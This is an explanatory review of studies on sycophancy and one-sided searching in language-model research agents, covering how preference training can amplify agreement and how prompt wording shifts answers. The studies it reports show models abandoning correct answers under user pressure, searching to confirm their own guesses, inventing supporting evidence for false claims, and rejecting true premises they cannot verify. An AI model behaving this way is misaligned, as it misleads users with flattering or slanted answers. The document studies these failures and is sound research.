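The trained models then tried a different task, the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed for children. The player places objects on a machine and has to work out which ones switch it on, and by what rule. The 32B model improved from 57% to 77%, but the 8B model's change, from 32% to 34%, could easily be chance. On competition mathematics, the trained 8B model solved 60% of the problems in one set after up to five retries, against 33% for the untrained version, while the 32B model showed no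 significant gain. Because the models were told after each failed attempt that their answer was wrong, the mathematics test measures how readily they change approach more than how they choose evidence.

### Which causes remain

The game has no retriever to rank results, and its prompt contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so two of the proposed causes are absent. The prompt also asks the model to discover the rule, not to support a particular guess, so following it literally doesn't lead to confirmatory tests either. The models still mostly tested cases where their own guess predicted a yes. Some other cause is therefore at work in the game. It could also slant a search, but the game can't show by how much.

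Preference training could still be partly responsible. The researchers didn't test any model that had only been pretrained. The models the paper calls "base" were already finished assistants, and lacked only the extra training on the game. Training on human ratings might teach a model to stand by an answer it has given, even when no user has expressed a view. The habit could equally come from pretraining on text by people who test their ideas this way. The results can't separate these explanations, though the imitation experiment shows that further training can change how a model tests its guesses.

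The format of the game may also matter, because the models had to state a guess before every test, whereas Wason's students could try several sets before committing to a rule. Stating a guess might make a model more likely to test it, and search agents don't normally have to state one. The study has no version without the forced guesses.

### Searches led by the model's own guess

An agent can also start a real search with a guess, since language models already know a great deal. Models had no prior knowledge of Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, which may be why the models' own guesses had little effect. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on questions about the real world and measured how much their prior knowledge guided the search.

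The researchers first removed all tools and gave six models four attempts at each question from four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions correctly at least once. The researchers then gave the models a search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, but removed every document that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant, or looked relevant but didn't help.

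| Model | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six did worse with the search tool than without it. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses from memory. An agent searching mainly to confirm its guess would have kept it and scored about as well as it did without tools. Instead, the agents often gave up answers they could have produced from memory, either because they found no support or because the misleading documents drew them away. The prompts also differed. The one without tools told the model to make its "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the search prompt told it to cross-check sources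 and avoid "unsupported speculation". Some of the drop may come from agents that followed the second instruction and declined to guess.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared, which gives better evidence that guesses guide the search. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries drew on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds. When a search returned a document supporting the correct answer, the models used that evidence within the next three rounds only 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time.

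An embedding retriever ranked the documents in these runs, and such retrievers can favor the answer a language model expects. But the retriever doesn't write the queries, so it can't be the direct source of their content. A query that comes from the model's own reasoning also doesn't have to be one-sided. On a puzzle with many clues, a good searcher thinks of candidate answers and checks them, and this could include several competing ones. The figures therefore show that the agent's own ideas guide much of the search, but not that it neglects the alternatives.

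If agents guess answers from memory, they should search differently when they can't remember an answer. To test this, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. On the older BrowseComp questions, the agents finished many searches within a few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer. On the new questions, most of these short searches disappeared and the agents searched for longer. Accuracy with search fell from 51–77% to 28–43%, even though human searchers solved about 30% of each set. This suggests that the models had relied on memory for the older questions, and that the new ones weren't simply harder.

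*NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images from Chinese online communities, describes one-sided searching more directly. Searching corrected a wrong answer on 33 of the 252 questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 28. The paper reports that the agent, Qwen3.5, often settled on a wrong hypothesis early and used later searches to reinforce it, without looking for evidence against it. The paper doesn't count how often this happened. The agent also had little chance to correct itself, because only 0.12% of its 1,623 web searches returned useful evidence.

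A search that follows the model's own ideas may also be harder for a user to redirect. In Pagadala and colleagues' runs, a wrong hint had no detectable effect on which pages Nemotron retrieved, as with Qwen3.5. The model's own candidates may still have guided most of the queries, but the researchers didn't trace where the queries came from.

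## Preference training and the pull towards agreement

In the number game, models favor their own guesses when no user has expressed a view. Preference training may explain a different habit, favoring the user's guess. Under this explanation, raters slightly prefer agreement to disagreement, and training amplifies that preference into a strong tendency to agree. This is mathematically possible, but studies of models whose developers published each training stage have found conflicting results on whether it happens. Those studies also measured the models' answers rather than their searches.

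### How a small preference becomes a large one

A reward model gives every answer a number, its reward. Developers fit the model to the raters' comparisons with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 in A's favor gives it a 73% chance. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

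Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers to the melatonin message. In each pair, one answer agrees that melatonin harms sleep and the other disagrees, but they are otherwise equally good. If the raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 times, the best fit is a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

The language model then trains to earn high rewards. If nothing else counted, it would learn to agree every time, because the agreeing answer always earns 0.20 more. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model, so training maximizes

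average reward − β × D

where β is the strength of the penalty and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved. If the original model agreed half the time and the new one agrees with probability p, then D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5). The table uses a β of 0.1, a reward of 0.20 for agreeing and a reward of 0 for disagreeing.

| Share of answers that agree | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
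|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 0.140 | 0.008 | 0.132 |
| 88% | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.131 |

The total peaks when the model agrees about 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference for agreement was only 55%. The peak can be calculated directly, because the best trade-off multiplies the original odds of agreeing by exp(gap/β). Here that is exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, which turns even odds into odds of 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

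The strength of the penalty, β, matters as much as the raters' preferences. With a β of 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, as often as the raters preferred agreement, but with a β of 0.05 it would agree 98% of the time.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The same relation applies. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO has an implicit reward for each answer, equal to β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. In the example, that is 0.1 × ln(0.88/0.50) for agreeing and 0.1 × ln(0.12/0.50) for disagreeing, a difference of 0.20, as before.

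The example gives the model only two possible answers, which differ only in whether they agree with the user. Real answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, which may matter more to raters. The example also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly and that training continues until it reaches the best trade-off. The 55%, the 0.1 and the even starting point are invented, and a model that began by agreeing 10% of the time would end at 45%. Finally, the example leaves out whether the user is right. If melatonin does harm sleep, the agreeing answer is the accurate one, and a preference for it does no damage.

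### Agreement at each stage of training

The idea that preference training causes sycophancy comes in large part from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The paper found that every assistant it tested became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, and that people and reward models often prefer well-written answers that agree with the user. These findings suggest that preference training is a cause, but the assistants were already fully trained, so the study couldn't show when they became sycophantic. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), later papers often repeated the explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training.

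Yang and colleagues ran that test with three benchmarks on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage. In SycEval, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then disputes the answer in stronger and stronger rebuttals, from a simple objection to one with a citation. The score is the share of responses that change a correct answer to a wrong one. In the opinion test, the user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT scores personal advice for traits such as validating the user and accepting their premises. On all three benchmarks, a higher score means more sycophancy.

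| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
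| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the agreement score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Most of the agreement was already there after instruction tuning, which produced by far the largest increase on the ELEPHANT advice questions.

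The paper reports that instruction-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy, but this summary figure overstates their share because it divides one raw score by the other without subtracting the neutral baseline. On the opinion test, where 50% is neutral, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after instruction tuning and 42.0 after preference training, so about 83% of its lean was already in place. That still supports the paper's conclusion that most of the lean came before preference training, though preference training added a sizable part.

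To find out which data might teach agreement, the researchers compared each model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading a text) for answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't. They then measured how far each training dataset pushed the activations in the agreeing direction. Instruction-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during instruction tuning as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from instruction tuning.

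This measure may partly track a cheerful tone. The highest-scoring datasets featured fictional characters and words such as "pleased" and "glad", while the lowest-scoring ones were dry and factual. The scores also don't rule out the preference data as a cause of the pull towards agreement, because the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones in all three model families.

Preference training could also have had an influence through the instruction-tuning data, because other companies' preference-trained models wrote a sizable portion of the examples. A model that learns from their answers could learn to agree before any preference training of its own. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but can't test it, since the makers of those models don't publish how they trained them. They scored a Stanford dataset of human preferences, and it showed less of the agreeing direction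 than either kind of training data, which is slight evidence against blaming human raters.

### A test in which pretrained models rarely gave way

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for pretrained models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave five families of models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a sentence in which the user favors a wrong option. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong option it suggested.

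| Family | Pretrained model gave way | Finished assistant gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are raw counts, and a pretrained model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to give way, but a gap of 11 to 5,950 is too large to dismiss. The pretrained Qwen model is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier finished assistants to filter and write some of its pretraining data, though Gupta and colleagues couldn't check this. If that is the reason, habits from one model's later training can carry over into the next model's pretraining.

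Gupta and colleagues' design can't isolate preference training, because it compares the first stage with the last and skips instruction tuning. They also found the vulnerability with cues that don't involve a user's opinion, such as distracting facts, mislabelled examples and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. OLMo 2 switched to the fake earlier answer in about 99% of cases. Later training therefore seems to make models more responsive to many kinds of cue in the prompt, including the user's view. Most of these cues aren't instructions, so literal instruction following doesn't explain the pattern either.

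Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, the pretrained model on which Tülu 3 8B is built. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it abandoned correct answers in 59.0% of cases and sided with the user's opinion in 72.1%. In Gupta and colleagues' test, it gave way only 11 times. The format probably accounts for much of the difference. A pretrained model continues text, and in written dialogues a speaker who is told "that's wrong" often backs down. No similar pattern pushes the model towards a particular letter on a multiple-choice test. "Agreement with the user" may therefore cover several behaviors that arise at different stages.

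### Preference data that contains almost no agreement

Blank and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, but with a narrower measure. They chose 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer in 12% of cases after instruction tuning and in 32% after DPO. Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give up its correct answer.

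The rise in OLMo 3 is much larger than the 3.3 points on SycEval, although the two papers tested the same stages of the same model. SycEval uses harder rebuttals, and agreement on it was 60.5% before DPO, so the two tests probably capture different degrees of pressure. Blank and colleagues found that every model gave way more often when the user named a specific wrong answer than when the user only objected. The wording of the challenge can therefore change the apparent size of a training effect.

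Their main contribution is an explanation of the rise in OLMo 3 that doesn't involve human raters. For each prompt in half of the preference data, the developers labelled an answer by Qwen3-32B as preferred and one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, assuming that the larger model would write better. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the outputs of a pool of 23 models.

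The larger Qwen model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training OLMo 3 on pairs made by a rule that marked the larger model's answers as preferred raised the rate at which it gave in to 35%. Reversing the labels cut that rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Tülu 3's rate more than doubled when it was trained on pairs made by the same rule, although its original preference data had lowered it slightly.

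The training pairs contain almost nothing that a reader would recognize as sycophancy. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs. The preferred answers agree with a stance in the prompt slightly less often (5.93%) than the rejected ones (6.41%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorses a user's false claim, it is preferred only 10.6% of the time.

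In the terms of the melatonin example, a preference rate of 10.6% is a reward gap of about −2.1, so training should have reduced agreement with false claims, but agreement rose. This is probably because DPO trains a model to resemble the writer of the preferred answers and differ from the writer of the rejected ones, including in habits that the training texts don't display. Training on the preferred answers without rejected answers for contrast produced less than half of the increase, which fits this explanation.

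So preference training can cause agreement even without a preference for agreement. This weakens the usual explanation, that raters favor responses that flatter them, but doesn't contradict it, because OLMo 3's data can't show what happens when people do the rating. The finding also explains why the three open models differ so much, since the effect depends on who wrote the preference pairs. All three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

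### Whether the pull reaches the search

Raters usually judge a research agent by its finished report, so its search queries affect the reward only through that report. Preference training should therefore push the agent towards agreeing with the user less strongly in its queries than in its answers.

Suppose the agent is equally likely at first to write a neutral or a slanted query, and a slanted one raises the chance of a report that agrees with the user from 50% to 60%. An agreeing report earns 0.20 more reward, so a slanted query earns 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 more on average. With the same penalty as before, and if the agent doesn't change how it turns documents into a report, training raises the share of slanted queries only to 55%. If the search engine responds so strongly to slant that the chance of an agreeing report is 20% after a neutral query and 80% after a slanted one, the share rises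 to 77%. If the engine returns the same documents either way, the share stays at 50%.

The retriever thus affects how much preference training can change an agent's queries. If it returns nearly the same results whatever stance a query takes, the agent gains little in training from slanted searches and can still please the rater by slanting the write-up. Raters who check citations would give the agent more reason to slant its searches, because an agreeing report that cites five supporting studies may score higher than one that cites none. Rewarding balanced or thorough reports would have the opposite effect.

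A model that has learned to agree with users might also search for evidence that supports their views, even if training never rewarded such searches. Blank and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because OLMo 3 learned to give way to objections even though the data it learned from contained hardly any. But a model might change its multiple-choice answers without changing its search queries.

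Developers also train agents on questions with known answers, rewarding them for being correct. This doesn't necessarily discourage agreement. If the training questions include no user opinions, the reward doesn't depend on how the agent treats them. If they do include opinions, the result depends on how often those are right. Suppose an agent that searches independently is correct 60% of the time. If users' guesses in training are correct 80% of the time, the agent gets more reward by adopting them, and it may learn to search only for support. If the guesses are correct 30% of the time, it gets more reward by ignoring them.

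The evidence on training models with reward for correct answers is mixed. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared how released models answered science questions after a user pushed a wrong answer. Models that reason at length before they answer usually resisted better than related models that don't. DeepSeek R1 resisted in 97% of cases on the easier of two question sets and 78% on the harder one, compared with 45% and 0.5% for DeepSeek V3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons at length, resisted in only 29% of cases on the harder set, compared with 81% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Related models also differ in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

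The open models allow a more direct comparison, and the result is different. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check. In Yang and colleagues' results, sycophancy rose during that stage in five of six comparisons, three times by less than 2 points. OLMo 3 had both of the larger rises, 4.1 points on SycEval and 11.7 points on agreement with users' opinions. No earlier stage had increased agreement with users' opinions as much. So rewarding correct answers didn't reduce agreement even on SycEval, whose questions have correct answers. The largest rise was on questions of opinion, which are more like contested research questions.

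Yang, Blank, Gupta and their colleagues compared training stages by scoring the models' answers and gave the models no search tool, so their results can't show whether any stage changes which queries an agent writes or which sources it opens. The models that searched in Xiao and Yu's experiment were all finished products. Evidence that preference training slants the search itself would require giving models the same search task at successive training stages. The present results are at most a reason to run that test on several models, since OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 already differ in their answers.

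### The user's opinion as evidence

All of these tests count a shift towards the user's view as sycophancy, at least when the user is wrong. But a model can't always detect the user's error, and it may shift partly because it treats the user's opinion as evidence.

*BASIL* tries to separate the two by changing who holds the opinion. A model first estimates the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end, from some evidence. It then repeats the estimate after being told that a named third person expects a particular outcome, and once more with "I" in place of that person's name. The change after the third person's opinion estimates how much weight the model gives to opinions in general, and *BASIL* attributes the further change when the opinion becomes the user's to sycophancy.

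Both changes are measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that shifts from different starting points can be compared. The table gives the results when the models stated their probabilities directly.

| Model | Shift towards a third person's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.20 |
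| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 (not significant) | 1.16 |

By these figures, a GPT-4o mini estimate that starts at 60% would rise to about 67% after a third person's opinion and to 69% after the user's. A Llama 3.2 3B estimate with the same starting point would fall to 58% after a third person's opinion but rise to 72% after the user's. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement therefore looks like ordinary use of evidence, while the small Llama models respond only to the user. The exact figures depend on the method. When the researchers sampled five estimates for each question, the further shift for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

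The extra weight on the user's view can be rational, because users often know things about their own situation that a stranger doesn't, and a model may have learned this from text. *BASIL* therefore adds a second test, which compares each final estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier probabilities. The user's opinion mostly increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too little. *BASIL* treats that reduction as accidental, not as better reasoning.

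*BASIL* also shows that preference training can reduce agreement. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on pairs in which the estimate closer to Bayes' rule was preferred, and the further shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.41. Instruction tuning on the most consistent estimates cut it to 0.12, but the shift towards a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. Like Blank and colleagues' reversed labels, these results suggest that the choice of training examples matters more than whether the training uses preferences.

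Models also defer to claims that no user has made. In their experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues replaced the insistent user with an earlier turn in which the assistant itself had named the wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, about half as much as it fell with the insistent user.

### Deference to sources

If models treat the user's opinion simply as evidence, they should process it much as they process evidence from other sources, differing only in how much weight they give it. Experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad point in that direction, since models followed experts and textbooks more readily than users. But Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, examined the model's internal processing and found that deference to users and deference to authorities are at least partly separate.

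Eight models first answered trivia questions in a plain form, then answered them again with an added note, "According to the verified source", followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. A comparison prompt attributed the same wrong answer to a user who claimed to be an expert and was "pretty sure". Most models followed the source more often than the user, although OLMo 2 followed both about equally.

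The researchers then recorded the activations of open models with and without each kind of note. The average difference is a "source direction" for the source note and a "user direction" for the user's claim. Removing a direction means subtracting the activations' component along it while the model answers. If one mechanism handled both kinds of claim, removing either direction should reduce both kinds of deference about equally. The table shows the change in wrong answers for Qwen3.5, in percentage points.

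| Direction removed | Wrong answer attributed to a verified source | Wrong answer attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| Assistant's persona (a control) | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Removing each direction mainly affected the kind of claim associated with it. Two other models, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.1, showed the same pattern. In OLMo 2, removing the control direction also had a large effect, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model's results.

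The result counts against the simplest version of the evidence account, in which the user is just another source with less authority. But it doesn't show that models agree with users to win approval, because a model could treat documents and personal testimony as two kinds of evidence and process them differently. There is also some overlap in Qwen3.5, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 16.8 points.

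Because of this separation, training a search agent to resist its users may leave it just as ready to believe what it retrieves. An agent could ignore the user's view that melatonin harms sleep and still put "harms" in its query because the word was in the message. If the search then returned five pages that blame melatonin, the agent might accept them because they come from sources rather than the user. A test that only checks whether the agent gives in to the user would miss this. Kumar and Chopra's experiments start with the claim already in the prompt, so they don't show how often an agent would retrieve such pages or what it would search for next.

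## Requests that already contain a conclusion or a priority

Some one-sided reports may be what the user asked for. An agent that returns four studies of harm could have learned in training to agree with users, or it could have followed a request that mentioned only harm. Which explanation fits depends partly on the wording, because different requests about the same claim call for different searches.

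### Four messages about one claim

| Message | What a literal reader would search for | What a reader who infers the purpose would search for |
|---|---|---|
| "Does melatonin harm sleep?" | Evidence that settles the question either way | The same, perhaps with doses and timing in case the user takes it |
| "I think melatonin harms sleep." | Nothing, because the message contains no request | Evidence on whether the belief is right |
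| "Find studies showing that melatonin harms sleep." | Studies that found harm | Studies that found harm, and enough of the rest to see how typical they are |
| "Why does melatonin harm sleep?" | Explanations of the harm | Whether it harms sleep at all, then explanations |

A literal reading leads to one-sided evidence only in the last two rows. "I think melatonin harms sleep" contains no request, so an agent that searches in response is guessing what the user wants. If it searches for support, literal instruction following can't be the reason.

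The right response to "Find studies showing that melatonin harms sleep" depends on why the user is asking. A student who has to argue one side of a debate needs only the studies of harm. Someone deciding whether to stop taking melatonin might type the same words but needs to know how those studies compare with the rest. An agent could serve both by collecting the studies of harm and adding a sentence on what most trials find, which would take at least one search for contrary evidence.

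The question "Why does melatonin harm sleep?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that melatonin harms sleep. "Has melatonin stopped harming your sleep?" also contains a presupposition, since answering either "yes" or "no" accepts that it used to. If melatonin doesn't harm sleep, the "why" question has no correct answer, so even a strictly literal agent has a reason to check the claim. The agent is unlikely to discover the mistake by accident, because with a query such as "how melatonin disrupts sleep" it searches for explanations, and people who explain an effect usually believe in it.

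### Stronger and weaker presuppositions

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tests how models respond as the wording of a message assumes a claim more and more strongly. Its dataset contains about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, most true or false and a few mixed, with five messages for each. The first message asks about the claim neutrally, the second expresses a tentative belief in it, and the third treats it as accepted. The fourth asks for help writing an article or report that supports the claim, and the fifth demands one.

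A language model then judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. A response to a false claim counted as accurate only if it disagreed. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Neutral question | Tentative belief | Accepted fact | Request for a supporting report | Demand for a supporting report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 68.7% | 63.4% | 50.2% | 29.6% |
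| Qwen3 8B | 80.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 67.9% | 61.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 71.1% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 77.9% | 74.5% | 68.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 70.3% | 58.8% |
| Average, false claims | 81% | 73% | 70% | 62% | 53% |
| Average, true claims | 69% | 76% | 78% | 81% | 84% |

Stronger wording made the models more likely to agree with a claim, whether it was true or false. For Qwen3 8B, the gains on true claims nearly cancelled the losses on false ones, and overall accuracy stayed between 67.0% and 68.3% at every level of wording strength. Letting the models reason raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points over answering directly, but accuracy on false claims still fell as the wording grew stronger.

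Much of that fall may come from models following instructions. Scores fell by 5 to 10 points when the message changed from a neutral question to a tentative belief. For every model except GPT-5 Mini, most of the fall came after that step, as the messages increasingly asked for supporting material. An essay supporting a false claim counts as inaccurate even though the user asked for it, so the score can't distinguish a model that accepted the claim from one that only wrote what was requested.

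The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim, along with the models' reasoning. In 43% of these responses, the models selected supporting information, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always in reply to the two kinds of writing request. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that the models treat agreement as the outcome the user wants. Literal compliance explains the invented evidence at least as well, because the models were asked for supporting sources and the paper describes no search tool that could have supplied any. An agent that can search might find real sources instead, but it could be similarly selective about which studies it opens.

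*Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses* (2026) reports related effects in prompting experiments on open models from five families (Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Llama). The models tended to reinforce premises in the user's query, and their conclusions changed with positive or negative framing. They also favored whatever came first or stood out in the prompt. The paper calls the first effect confirmation bias, but that effect concerns which premises a model accepts in its answer, not which evidence it collects.

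### The cost of checking every assumption

An agent could check every presupposition before it starts to search. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that this can make ordinary question answering worse. The paper compared methods on four benchmarks that mix questions containing a false presupposition with normal questions, whose presuppositions are true. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the response clearly identified and explained a false presupposition or made no attempt to correct a true one. Methods that did better on the flawed questions tended to do worse on the normal ones.

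The importance of this trade-off depends on how common flawed questions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false presupposition in about 13%. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. They then calculated an overall score:

overall score = 0.13 × score on flawed questions + 0.87 × score on normal questions

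A method that loses one point on normal questions has to gain 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7 points, on flawed ones to break even. The largest possible gain on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points, so no gain on flawed questions can offset a loss of more than about 0.6 points on normal ones. By this measure, giving the model the question with no warning about false assumptions worked best.

The calculation gives a lost point the same weight on either kind of question, but accepting a false belief about a cancer treatment may do more damage than several needless corrections. False assumptions may also be more common in some fields. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, describes leading questions about treatment as common and a high percentage of them as potentially misleading. If 40% of questions contained a false assumption, a gain of 1.5 points on those would offset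 a loss of one point on the rest.

Fact-checking was the weak step. On a set of cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Web search didn't help with the true ones, since the model accepted 33% of them without any outside evidence. On a set of simpler factual questions, it accepted 76% of the true presuppositions with web search and 74% without. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject whatever they can't prove. A research agent that does this might dispute a well-established effect of melatonin because its first search didn't confirm it.

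Taking a question's premise at face value is usually sensible, since most premises are true. It does the most harm on contested questions, where one-sided evidence matters most.

### Turning statements into questions

A simpler remedy is to reword the user's message without checking its premise. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The experiments varied whether the message was a question, how certain it sounded, whether it affirmed or denied something, and whether it attributed the view to "I" or to "the user". Sycophancy was substantially higher when the message wasn't a question. It also rose steadily with the certainty of the statement and was stronger in the first person. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more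 reliably than simply telling it not to be sycophantic.

Literal instruction following predicts part of this. An agent that only follows literal instructions has more reason to weigh the evidence when the user writes "Does melatonin harm sleep?" than "I think melatonin harms sleep", because only the question requests a judgment. The effect of certainty is harder to explain this way, since "I'm convinced that melatonin harms sleep" contains no more of a request than the "I think" version. A model that seeks approval would respond to the difference in certainty, as would one that treats the user's confidence as evidence.

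The role a prompt gives the model can matter even more than the phrasing. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user on 93% of test items when the prompt set up a casual chat between friends. The rate fell to 5% with no persona and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. The paper describes the agreement as elicited by the prompt, and a casual persona is arguably an instruction to be agreeable. Companies write standing instructions for their research agents, so even before a user types anything, those instructions could affect how readily the agent will agree.

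Leading phrasing doesn't always produce agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of tag questions like the one in its title, cites two examples. Braun rephrased classification questions as statements to agree or disagree with and found a bias towards "no". Tjuatja and colleagues found that preference-trained models were less sensitive than pretrained ones to survey items phrased for agreement. This second result conflicts, at least for surveys, with the idea that models follow leading wording because of preference training.

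Dubois and colleagues measured answers, and their remedy of turning statements into questions might help less with searches. Converting "I think melatonin harms sleep" into "Does melatonin harm sleep?" removes the user's belief but keeps the word "harm". If the agent copies its query from the converted question, a keyword engine with stemming will still favor documents that contain that word. To remove the slant from the results as well, the agent would need a query like "melatonin effects on sleep", which is closer to Bing's "nuclear energy pros and cons".

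### One added sentence about growth or resilience

A user can also direct a search without asserting anything. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents with web search, one using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One version of the prompt made only this request, and the other two ended with a sentence asking for special attention to either long-term growth potential or long-term business resilience. Each agent ran each version six times, for a total of 36 runs and 450 search queries.

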